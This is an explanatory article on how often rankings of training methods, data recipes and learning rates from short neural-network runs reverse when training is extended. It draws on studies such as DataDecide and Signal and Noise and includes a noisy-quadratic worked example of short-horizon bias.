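# How often short training comparisons reverse when runs are extended

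## What a short training comparison measures

A short training comparison is an experiment for choosing between two or more ways of training a neural network. Researchers train a network briefly with each method, measure the remaining error, and use the method with the lowest error for a much longer and more expensive run. The methods may differ in the rule that updates the network, the network's architecture, the training data or a single numerical setting. The comparison is reliable only if the method that is ahead after the short run is also ahead after the long one. Sometimes the order changes, and the researchers end up using the weaker method for the long run. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from language models, especially from pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training.

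### The parts of a training run

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or a piece of one. The model's parameters, which number from millions to trillions, determine those probabilities. In one training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that follow, and calculates a gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly. A run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The training horizon is the run's planned length, measured in steps, tokens or passes over the data.

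The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. Validation loss is the same average on text held out of training, and lower is better. A loss of 3.263, for example, corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 26 equally likely tokens. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) lowered the validation loss of one of their small models from 3.298 to 3.263 by changing two settings. Gaps between competing methods are often of this size, a few hundredths.

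An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The standard one for language models is AdamW, which updates each parameter w as follows:

new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the update. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. The researcher chooses its strength, λ. At a learning rate of 0.008 and a λ of 0.1, both from the same small-model experiment, each step removes 0.08% of every parameter. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap replace the middle term with one computed from whole matrices of parameters at once.

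The learning rate normally changes during a run according to a schedule. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) raised it over the first 2,000 steps (the warmup), held it constant, and then lowered it almost to zero over the last 20% of the tokens (the cooldown). A cosine schedule, the main alternative, lowers the rate gradually from the end of the warmup, so the researcher must choose the length of the run before it begins.

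Horizons are easier to compare across models of different sizes when expressed as Chinchilla multiples. The multiple is the number of training tokens divided by 20 times the number of parameters. The name and the factor of 20 come from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that about 20 training tokens per parameter give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. For a model with 130 million parameters, 1x is 2.6 billion tokens and 8x is 20.8 billion. Wen and colleagues leave the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of the count, so 1x may differ somewhat between papers. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) call the same ratio the overtraining factor and take it up to 256x. With their batch size, a 51-million-parameter model needs about 1,950 steps for 1x and nearly 500,000 for 256x.

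Developers often train far past 1x because a small model trained on more text can match a larger one and costs less to run. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, which is about 183x.

### Why researchers use short runs

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports compute use in unusual detail. The main run for SmolLM3 took 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The team's standard small experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight processors about a day and a half, or some 290 GPU-hours. The full run therefore used as much compute as roughly 950 small ones. The team ran more than 100 experiments during development and could not have tested each choice at full length. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 11.8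 trillion tokens, likewise says that a full-length run occupies the hardware for months and uses several hundred thousand GPU-hours, and that few projects have the budget for a second.

Even small experiments can add up to a large expense. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Much of the rest went to experiments at various scales, but it also covered synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

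There are two ways to reduce the compute an experiment needs. One is to keep the model and cut the tokens, as Hugging Face did when it trained its full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The other is to train a smaller model. If tokens shrink in proportion to parameters, compute falls with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

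Small experiments can give the right answer. Lourie and colleagues trained hundreds of models of 4 to 134 million parameters to revisit an old dispute about where to place the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a workable range. Their results favoured the placement that the field had taken nearly three years to settle on. The study used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

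Hugging Face concludes from its own experience that a change that hurts in a small experiment can safely be dropped, while a change that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it. Testing improvements for longer is sound advice, but the rule about dropping changes has at least one counterexample. Everett and Qiu found that ADANA, a variant of AdamW that averages gradients over ever longer periods, trailed Muon at short horizons such as 1x, where the rule would have discarded it, but passed Muon at the longest horizons they tested.

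### Three ways to extend a run

"Training for longer" can mean three different things, and papers do not always make clear which one they tested.

A researcher may let a run continue and evaluate a later checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters. This takes little extra compute, but a checkpoint from the middle of a schedule is a poor substitute for a finished model. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints were slightly worse on standard language tasks (49.06% against 49.38% accuracy at 40 billion tokens). The gap became large after brief further training on worked problems. Given 16 attempts at each of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the model from the complete run solved 17.96% and the model from the checkpoint solved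 9.38%.

A second option is to plan a new run whose schedule ends at the longer horizon. Everett and Qiu did this at every multiple they tested, so their results are comparable across horizons. A schedule with a constant phase makes this possible with less compute, because runs of different lengths can share their early steps. Ajroldi and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate for up to 300 billion tokens and branched off separate cooldowns that ended at 6, 12, 20 billion tokens and so on. Each branch is a complete run for its own horizon, and they estimate that this approach roughly halved the compute compared with cosine schedules.

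The third is to enlarge the model as well, as nearly every real project does between its experiments and its final run. Enlarging the model can have the opposite effect to training for longer. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of Muon and Soap over AdamW grew with the amount of data at a fixed model size but shrank as the model grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed only about 1.1 times as many tokens to match them. A curve they fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1x, though they did not train a model of that size. An experimenter who changes model size and training length at the same time cannot tell which of them changed the ranking.

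Suppose that a team compares methods A, B and C on a 130-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, stops at 1x, and then extends the comparison in each of the three ways. The losses here are invented:

| Reading | Parameters | Tokens | A | B | C | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, constant rate | 130 million | 2.6 billion | 3.50 | 3.53 | 3.56 | A |
| Later checkpoint of the same run | 130 million | 20.8 billion | 3.28 | 3.24 | 3.30 | B |
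| New run with its own cooldown | 130 million | 20.8 billion | 3.12 | 3.14 | 3.09 | C |
| New run, larger model | 1.2 billion | 192 billion | 2.66 | 2.69 | 2.70 | A |

B is ahead at the later checkpoint. When the schedule is planned for the same 20.8 billion tokens, C gains the most from the cooldown and finishes first. On the larger model, A is ahead again, so a team that cared only about that model would have chosen correctly from the short run.

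A crossing is a point where the loss curves of two methods change order. In the example, A and B cross somewhere between 2.6 and 20.8 billion tokens of the constant-rate run. A reversal occurs when the method ahead in the short comparison is behind at the end of the long one. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. Wen and colleagues saw the curves of some optimizers cross several times while the learning rate fell, and a second crossing restores the original order. A reversal can also occur without a crossing in any single run. For example, C might trail A throughout the short run and lead it throughout a separately planned long one. Some papers plot final loss against horizon, using a different run for each point, and a crossing in such a plot marks a reversal.

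### Four explanations of a reversal

Chance alone produces some reversals. Two runs of the same method differ slightly because the initial parameters and the order of the batches are random. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens five times and reports that the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of nearly 0.012. If one method were truly better by 0.01 and the noise followed a bell curve, the worse method would still have the lower loss in about one pair of runs in five. If the two methods were equally good, the short and long comparisons would disagree half the time. These figures come from a setting with very little data, and researchers can find the noise in other settings only by repeating runs. Repeating runs of large models takes a lot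 of compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise in benchmark scores from the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run.

Comparing runs before their learning rate schedules finish gives another kind of false ranking. Ajroldi and colleagues compared five learning rates, from 0.00025 to 0.004, before and after the cooldown. The lowest rate consistently had the lowest loss before the cooldown, but the best rate afterwards was up to four times as high. Large updates add noise that raises the loss while they continue, and the cooldown removes much of that noise. The early loss accurately measured the unfinished model but did not show which rate would produce the best finished model.

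Reversals also arise when researchers tune each method's settings at one horizon and keep them at another, because the best settings change with the length of the run. In experiments by Ajroldi and colleagues at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell as the number of tokens grew. Everett and Qiu found that the best weight decay rose roughly with the square root of the Chinchilla multiple, so a value that suits 1x is about four times too small at 16x. A method whose old settings work poorly at a new horizon can therefore lose a long comparison that it would have won with retuned settings. Everett and Qiu cite such a case from a 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, in which Soap overtook an optimizer called AdEMAMix at long horizons. AdEMAMix regained its lead when the experimenters retuned one of its settings for the longer run.

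Poor tuning can also look like an effect of model size. Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random and counted how many gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best. At 4 million parameters 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A careless search is therefore more likely to misjudge a method on a small model, so the ranking of methods may change with size even if the order of their best achievable losses stays the same.

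The remaining explanation is that the methods really do behave differently over long runs. One lowers the loss quickly and then levels off, while another starts slowly and keeps improving. This kind of reversal should still appear when all runs complete their schedules, settings are retuned and runs are repeated. Soap and Muon are a likely example. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer at several horizons and compared only finished runs. They found that Muon was ahead up to 4x, but Soap was ahead of it at 8x. Everett and Qiu searched for the learning rate again at every horizon and also saw Soap pass Muon at the longest horizons for their 51- and 124-million-parameter models. They did not retune every other setting, so tuning may still explain part of the change.

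## How often early rankings turn out wrong

In *DataDecide*, the largest direct test of small training comparisons, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models of various sizes on 25 different text collections. Roughly 20% of pairs of collections came out in the wrong order at 150 million parameters, judged by the ranking at 1 billion. Other measured rates run from under 5% to more than half, because researchers have compared different things, such as learning algorithms, network designs and training texts, and have measured success in different ways. Few of these experiments change only the length of training, so the rates are not interchangeable.

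### Converting a rank correlation into a reversal rate

Some papers report decision accuracy, the share of pairs for which the small experiment picks the eventual winner. The reversal rate is whatever remains. Others report a rank correlation, and the easiest of these to convert is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of candidates. Let C be the number of pairs that the short and long comparisons put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. Then

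tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Without ties, C + D is the total number of pairs, so

reversal rate = D / (C + D) = (1 − tau) / 2

Twenty-five candidates form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. At a tau of 0.6, 240 pairs keep their order and 60 (20%) reverse. At a tau of 0, half of the pairs reverse, as would be expected from shuffling the candidates at random. At a tau of 0.9, 5% of pairs still reverse.

Spearman's correlation, which compares the two lists of ranks, cannot be converted exactly to a reversal rate because it gives extra weight to candidates that move many places. The rate can be estimated if the short and long scores follow a joint normal distribution. A Spearman correlation of 0.6 then corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.42 and a reversal rate of about 29%.

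### Classical learning algorithms

The oldest evidence comes from algorithms such as decision trees and logistic regression, which predict a category from a table of measurements. A learning curve for such an algorithm plots its error against the number of training examples, with the algorithm trained to completion at every point. A training curve plots error against steps or epochs (passes over the data) within a single run. Viering and Loog (2021) distinguish the two in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and warn that many researchers use one name for both. When two learning curves cross, the better algorithm depends on the amount of data, which is related to but different from depending on training time.

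Learning curves often cross. Viering and Loog give most weight to a study of decision trees and logistic regression, whose curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets (42%). Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with few examples, and trees did better with many. Trees tended to do better in the end when the categories were easy to separate. Another study compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, and found that their curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets (47%).

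These fractions could underestimate or overestimate the reversal rate. They could be too low because a dataset can run out before the curves meet, which hides some crossings. They could be too high because a crossing causes a reversal only if it falls between the small sample and the large one.

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured crossings for many more pairs. Their database holds the learning curves of 28 algorithms on 265 datasets, with training sets that start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time, and 25 repeats at each size. On a curated subset of 72 datasets, they took the cases where algorithm A leads algorithm B at 16 examples and calculated the fraction in which A finishes behind. This fraction is a reversal rate in the strict sense. They plot it for every pair but do not average it into a single figure. Crossings are rare in some groups of algorithms and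 common in others.

Yan and colleagues then tested how these crossings affect successive halving, which tries all candidates on a small budget, drops the worst and repeats with a larger budget. Among five algorithms whose curves rarely crossed, the procedure almost always chose the best or second best. Among five whose curves often crossed, it missed both in about 80% of cases when it began with 16 examples, which is worse than the 60% expected from a random choice. The difference between the groups narrowed when the search began with 59 examples. They picked the second group for its frequent crossings, so 80% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate. They also ran every algorithm at its default settings, and tuning might remove some of the crossings.

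Some algorithms temporarily get worse as they receive more data, so an early ranking can misplace them. About 14% of the curves in the database departed significantly from the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. In linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, the error often peaked when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of measurements per example. Small neural networks had peaks too, but many of these came from how the software formed batches. When the batch size did not divide the training set evenly, the last batch could contain only one or a few examples, which disturbed training. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range removed the peaks.

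### Neural networks after a few epochs

Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023), in *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, drew 200 random configurations of a small neural network, varying the learning rate, batch size, layer sizes and other settings. They trained each configuration for one epoch, then trained the best three for 100 epochs and kept the winner. This took 200 + 300 = 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 configurations in full. On their main example, a ship propulsion problem from the HPOBench collection, both procedures reached about the same test error.

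A second collection, LCBench, covers 35 datasets, with full runs of 50 epochs. One-epoch selection gave a higher final test loss than training every configuration in full on 28 datasets, and the same loss (to two decimal places) on the other 7. The median difference was 0.02, and the largest was 0.13, on a dataset where full training reached a loss of 5.24. The best configuration evidently often failed to reach the top three after one epoch, but one of those three was usually almost as good.

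These problems may be unusually easy. Egelé and colleagues plotted 1,000 training curves and found that the good and bad configurations had already separated in the first epoch. The learning rates in the HPOBench search range from 0.0005 to 0.1, so the candidates differ far more than the few finalists a careful team would compare. Egelé and colleagues call for harder benchmarks on which one-epoch selection would fail.

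Network designs are harder to tell apart. NAS-Bench-201 contains training records for 15,625 small image classifiers, which differ in which of five operations they use on each of six connections. *RANK-NOSH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared their ranking after each epoch with their ranking after all 200. Of the designs in the bottom half at epoch 10, about 30% had moved into the top half by the end, compared with the 50% expected from random reshuffling.

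Wang and colleagues also report that the Spearman correlation with the final ranking reached 0.6 after a few epochs, which implies that about 29% of pairs reversed if the bell-curve assumption holds. Under the same assumption, the share of designs that stay in their half equals the decision accuracy, so the 70% figure implies a similar reversal rate of 30%. The early accuracies come from unfinished 200-epoch runs, and the learning-rate schedule may account for some of the reversals.

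Optimizer settings have carried over well from short runs to long ones. *TaskSet* is a collection of 1,162 small training problems whose networks mostly have between ten thousand and one million parameters. In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) ran 1,000 settings from each of five optimizer families on every problem. They used five random seeds per setting and trained for 10,000 steps each time, for about 29 million runs in total. They then built an ordered list of settings to try. The first setting had the best average result over all the problems, and each later one most improved on the best result from those before it.

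Metz and colleagues tried the list on two much larger networks. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the list produced a setting slightly better than the usual recipe for that network after 67 attempts. They also trained a language model with 53 million parameters for 100,000 steps, ten times as long as the runs behind the list. The list clearly beat both Adam (the optimizer from which AdamW derives) at a fixed learning rate and the default settings with a tuned learning rate.

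Short runs on small problems can evidently find settings worth trying in long ones. But the experiment gives no reversal rate, because the long runs were used to pick the best entry on the list. It took 67 attempts to beat the standard ResNet-50 recipe, which suggests that the settings on the list carried over better than their order did. Within the collection, lists also worked less well on networks much larger or smaller than those used to build them.

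### Training data for language models

*DataDecide* comes closest to the decisions that language-model developers make. It compares 25 training datasets, which Magnusson and colleagues call data recipes. Some are well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are variants made by filtering a collection more strictly, leaving out one kind of text or mixing two collections. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on every recipe with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 GPU-hours. To save compute, they stopped the second and third seeds early for models below 1 billion parameters.

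Each model's score was its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The team decided which recipe in a pair was better by averaging the scores of three complete runs at 1 billion parameters. A single run at 150 million parameters predicted the winner in about 80% of the 300 pairs, equivalent to a tau of about 0.6. Such a run needs about 2% of the compute of one at 1 billion. The share of winners predicted correctly rose steadily with the compute spent on the small experiment, by a similar amount for each tenfold increase.

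The experiment varies model size and training length together. Every complete run used 100 tokens per parameter, or 5x Chinchilla, so going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters also raised the token count from 15 billion to 100 billion. The 20% reversal rate therefore applies to a larger model trained for proportionally longer. If the 150-million-parameter models had been trained on 100 billion tokens, their rankings might have reversed more often or less often. In Wen and colleagues' optimizer experiments, increasing model size and increasing training length had opposite effects on the gap between methods, which shows why the effect of one can't be used to estimate the effect of the other.

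Magnusson and colleagues also compared finishing a small model with stopping a larger one early. For the same compute, the two predicted the winning recipes equally well, despite evidence that checkpoints from the middle of a schedule are poor substitutes for finished models. This is probably because all recipes at a given size used the same learning rate, batch size and schedule, so stopping early affected them about equally. Stopping early could favor one side in a comparison between two learning rates or two optimizers.

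Ranking the recipes at one small size cannot foresee a crossing that happens at a larger size. Extrapolation could, in principle, so the team tested eight ways of doing it with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. The standard version first fits

L(C) = A / C^α + E

to the final losses of at least three model sizes. Here C is the compute, L is the loss on the benchmark's answers, and A, α and E are constants chosen separately for each recipe. A second, S-shaped curve converts the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy, and the recipe with the highest prediction wins. None of the eight versions made better decisions than simple ranking for the same compute. Even the better ones missed the true accuracy at 1 billion parameters by about 3 percentage points on average, which is enough to swap two similar recipes.

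It is unclear how many of the reversals were real. The curves that Magnusson and colleagues plotted for the recipes crossed frequently, even though the researchers reason that simple ranking could not do so well if the curves crossed often between the small and large sizes. Some of the crossings must be noise, since repeated runs of the same recipe at 1 billion parameters had standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points.

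### Why close candidates change places

The reversal rate also depends heavily on the test used to rank the models. In *Signal and Noise*, the decision accuracy of the same 150-million-parameter models was 93% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but 74% on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, it was 46%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Models this small solve so few of the word problems that luck largely determines their order.

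*Signal and Noise* traces these differences to two quantities. The signal is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, and the noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints. Both are divided by the average score. Neither predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. HellaSwag has little noise, but the recipes' scores are close together. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the scores are further apart, but a single 1-billion-parameter model's score varied by up to 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints.

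The same reasoning applies to an individual pair of recipes. Suppose the random error in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the upper end of what Magnusson and colleagues found. A single comparison would then pick the worse recipe 36% of the time if the true difference is 1 point, and 4% of the time if it is 5 points.

A finer measure can remove some of the reversals. Accuracy counts only whether the model ranks the right answer first. Bits per byte measures how much probability the model gives to the text of the right answer, so it registers small improvements that accuracy misses. In *Signal and Noise*, switching to bits per byte raised decision accuracy from 74% to 95% on HellaSwag and from 46% to 77% on GSM8K. For the average score over 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 77% to 84%, which removed more than a quarter of the reversals. Magnusson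 and colleagues found a similar benefit when they ranked the small models by probabilities and the large ones by accuracy. On five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and two programming tests, more than 80% of decisions were correct with 0.01% of the compute, roughly what their 10-million-parameter run used.

*Signal and Noise* also varies training length alone, comparing the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models partway through training with their ranking at the end. Averaging each model's score over recent checkpoints made the two rankings agree more closely at almost every stopping point. Some apparent reversals between an early checkpoint and the end of a run therefore come from fluctuations in scores between checkpoints.

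The table collects the measured rates. Only the last three rows count reversed pairs directly.

| Source | Candidates | Short budget | Long budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viering and Loog | Decision trees and logistic regression, 36 datasets | Small samples | Large samples | Classification performance | Curves cross on 42% of datasets |
| Viering and Loog | Naive Bayes and logistic regression, 15 datasets | Small samples | Large samples | Classification performance | Curves cross on 47% of datasets |
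| Yan and colleagues | 5 algorithms whose curves often cross | Search starting at 16 examples | Largest training set | Error rate | Search misses the best two in about 80% of cases (chance: 60%) |
| Egelé and colleagues | 200 network configurations, 35 datasets | 1 epoch, then 3 finalists in full | 50 epochs for all | Test loss | Worse final choice on 80% of datasets, by a median of 0.02 over all 35 |
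| Wang and colleagues | Image-classifier designs | 10 epochs | 200 epochs | Validation accuracy | About 30% of the bottom half finish in the top half |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 data recipes | 150 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Average accuracy on 10 benchmarks | About 20% of pairs reverse |
| *Signal and Noise* | The same 25 recipes | The same | The same | Accuracy on one benchmark | 7% (ARC Easy) to 54% (GSM8K) of pairs reverse |
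| *Signal and Noise* | The same 25 recipes | The same | The same | Bits per byte, average of 30 benchmarks | 16% of pairs reverse |

### Why published examples do not give a rate

Papers on training methods report many reversals, such as ADANA overtaking Muon in Everett and Qiu's experiments. Counting them does not show how common reversals are, because nobody knows how many comparisons they came from. Reversals are also more interesting than rankings that hold, so researchers are more likely to report them and to extend runs where they expect them.

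Another kind of selection hides reversals. A team that drops a method after a short test normally never trains it at full length, so it can't find out whether the method would have won. Magnusson and colleagues point out that in earlier work on choosing training data, researchers trained one large model on the chosen data and took its good performance as support for the choice, without training a large model on the rejected data. Measuring a reversal rate requires long runs for the losers as well as the winners, which is why the best figures come from models of 1 billion parameters or fewer.

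### Reversals among the best candidates

The error rate across all pairs is a poor measure of errors among the few candidates a developer would seriously consider. Among 25 recipes, the best five form only 10 of the 300 pairs. If all 10 were in the wrong order, they would add just over 3 percentage points to the overall rate. Most of the other pairs compare a strong recipe with a weak one, or two recipes lower in the ranking.

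The leading candidates should reverse more often than average, because they tend to be close together. A candidate can also reach the top of a short comparison through a lucky seed or fast early learning, which makes reversals more likely. Wang and colleagues tested the extreme case of no training at all, scoring the designs in NAS-Bench-201 with three formulas that need only an untrained network. Across all designs, the best formula had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with final accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Within the top 1% of designs, its correlation was 0.37. For another formula, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.13. If the bell-curve conversion held in both groups, that drop would mean a rise in the reversal rate from about 23% to about 46%.

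Egelé and colleagues found, by contrast, that on the ship-propulsion problem the ranks of good configurations settled after about 5 epochs while those of bad ones kept changing. The two findings are compatible because a configuration can stay among the best few dozen of 1,000 throughout training while its exact place among them changes. This is also why their procedure trained three finalists in full instead of relying on the leader after one epoch.

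Reversals are frequent between methods that are nearly equal, but each one adds little to the final error. Regret is the final error of the chosen method minus that of the best one available. In the earlier calculation with 2 points of noise, a true gap of 1 point led to the wrong choice 36% of the time, for an average regret of 0.36 points. A gap of 5 points led to an average regret of only 0.19 points, because the wrong choice was so rare. Average regret is highest, at just under half a point, when the gap is about 2 points.

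Wang and colleagues' search procedure shows the same thing in practice. It stopped most designs after 10, 50 or 100 epochs and used 5,550 epochs in total, compared with the 20,000 needed to train all 100 candidates in full. Its validation accuracy matched that of the full-length search on one image dataset, at 73.49%, and was 46.37% instead of 46.71% on another.

The harm from a wrong choice is limited in this way only when noise causes the reversal. If one method keeps improving after another has levelled off, the gap grows as training continues, and a short comparison that ends before the ranking reverses can lead to choosing a much worse method.

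## Learning-rate schedules and the order of loss curves

Two runs that differ only in their learning rate can change order more than once, for reasons that can be worked out by hand. The same reasons explain why, in the experiments by Ajroldi and colleagues, the learning rate that looked best before the cooldown could be too low for the finished model. An unfinished schedule can also distort comparisons between network designs or optimizers, because a high learning rate may worsen the loss of some more than others.

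### Steep and flat directions

A network's loss depends on all of its parameters at once. Some combined changes to the parameters are in steep directions, where a small movement changes the loss a lot, while others are in flat directions, where the parameters must move a long way before the loss changes much.

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient. The gradient is large in a steep direction, so training gets close to the minimum within a few steps. In a flat direction the gradient is small, and covering the same distance may take thousands of steps. A learning rate ten times as high reduces that number to about a tenth.

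A high learning rate makes training noisier. Each gradient estimate comes from one batch of text, so it contains some random error. At the bottom of a steep direction, the true gradient is close to zero and the estimate is nearly all error. Each step moves the parameters off the bottom, later steps pull them back, and they keep jittering around it. A higher rate widens this jitter, which adds more to the loss.

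A cooldown removes most of the jitter and keeps the progress made along the flat directions. As the learning rate falls, the random part of each update shrinks, and the weights settle quickly along the steep directions. A cooldown does less for a run that used a low rate from the start, because that run has little jitter to remove and has not moved far along the flat directions.

### A worked example

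Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this trade-off with a noisy quadratic, a model problem in which each direction has its own curvature and its own noise. For one direction, let x be the distance from the best value, h the curvature, η the learning rate and s the variance of the random error in the gradient. A step multiplies x by (1 − ηh) and adds a random error with variance η²s. The average of x² therefore changes as follows:

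E[x²] → (1 − ηh)² E[x²] + η² s

The shrinking and the added noise balance when

E[x²] = ηs / (h(2 − ηh))

For small rates, this floor is nearly proportional to η.

This example has one steep direction with h = 1 and one flat direction with h = 0.01. In each, s equals h, a choice Wu and colleagues made on the grounds that gradient noise in networks tends to follow the curvature. x² starts at 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one, so the average loss, half the sum of h · E[x²], starts at 1, half from each direction. The table compares learning rates of 0.5 and 0.05 (rounding causes differences of 0.001 in some totals).

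| Point in the run | Rate 0.5: steep | Rate 0.5: flat | Rate 0.5: loss | Rate 0.05: steep | Rate 0.05: flat | Rate 0.05: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 0.167 | 0.476 | 0.643 | 0.305 | 0.498 | 0.802 |
| Step 30 | 0.167 | 0.370 | 0.537 | 0.035 | 0.485 | 0.520 |
| Step 100 | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.013 | 0.452 | 0.465 |
| Step 30, after a 10-step cooldown | 0.055 | 0.391 | 0.446 | 0.051 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
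| Step 100, after a 10-step cooldown | 0.055 | 0.195 | 0.249 | 0.011 | 0.455 | 0.466 |

At constant rates, the loss curves cross twice. The high rate has the lower loss at first because it reaches its floor in the steep direction almost at once. After step 17, the low rate has the lower loss because it has settled closer to the bottom of that direction. After step 40, the high rate is ahead again because its progress in the flat direction now outweighs its jitter. Someone who stopped the comparison at step 30 would pick the rate that is clearly worse at step 100.

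The last two rows add a cooldown that lowers each rate in equal stages over the final ten steps (0.45, 0.40 and so on down to zero for the higher rate). At step 30, the cooldown cuts the high-rate loss from 0.537 to 0.446 by removing about two thirds of the jitter. The low-rate run ends slightly worse than it would have without a cooldown, because its loss was still falling and the cooldown slows that fall. The high rate is now ahead at step 30, as it is at step 100, so thirty steps were enough to identify the better rate when both runs finished their schedules.

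The result also depends on the batch size. Making the batch 16 times as large divides s by 16. If the rest of the example stays the same, the high rate then has the lower loss at every step, so the curves never cross.

### Short-horizon bias

Wu and colleagues use the term "short-horizon bias" for the way short comparisons favor low learning rates. They studied meta-optimization, in which software tunes the learning rate by training briefly, checking the loss and adjusting. On a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions, they compared three ways of setting the learning rate and the momentum (the share of each update that carries over into the next) for 250 steps. A greedy procedure, which always chose the values that gave the lowest loss one step later, ended at a loss of 63.86. The best fixed values ended at 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the final loss at 4.25. The optimized schedule hardly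 reduced the loss in the steepest directions at first. After about 50 steps it began to lower the rate, and the loss dropped sharply.

In the same problem, Wu and colleagues also measured how each fixed learning rate performed after various numbers of steps. Low rates looked best, but when they continued the same runs for another 50 steps with a falling rate, the runs that had started with higher rates looked best. The results before and after the extra steps had little visible relation.

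The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise from the 1,000-direction problem, the greedy procedure did as well as the optimized schedule. They also proved that greedy choices are optimal for plain gradient descent when all directions have the same curvature and noise. They suggest that larger batches, or optimizers that even out the curvature, might make short comparisons of learning rates more reliable.

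They found the same bias in real networks. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, they searched for the best starting learning rate and speed of decay at horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then trained with each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen at 100 steps gave a final training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the one chosen at 20,000. The differences in classification error were much smaller, although the schedule chosen at 1,000 steps had a noticeably worse test error than the ones chosen at longer horizons.

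Removing noise only from the short test did not help. When Wu and colleagues reused a single batch for all five steps of each look-ahead, the software set very high rates and training became unstable. The bias also does more damage in automatic tuning, where the software can lower the rate repeatedly, than when a person compares two fixed rates once.

### Reading a cosine run before it ends

Without warmup, a cosine schedule for a run of T steps with peak rate P sets the learning rate at step t to

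η(t) = ½ · P · (1 + cos(πt/T))

Halfway through a run with a cosine schedule that decays to zero, the learning rate is still half its peak. A run planned for half the length, with the same peak, has trained on the same number of tokens by then and has finished its cooldown. The longer run has taken larger steps, since its learning rates up to that point add up to about 64% more, but its loss understates what it has learned because it has not yet had its cooldown.

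Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the problem in their 2022 Chinchilla study. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues repeated the test in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) and found that the best model at each length always came from the cosine run planned to end there. Continuing a run past its planned end also works poorly, because the learning rate is by then too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss jump and recover only slowly.

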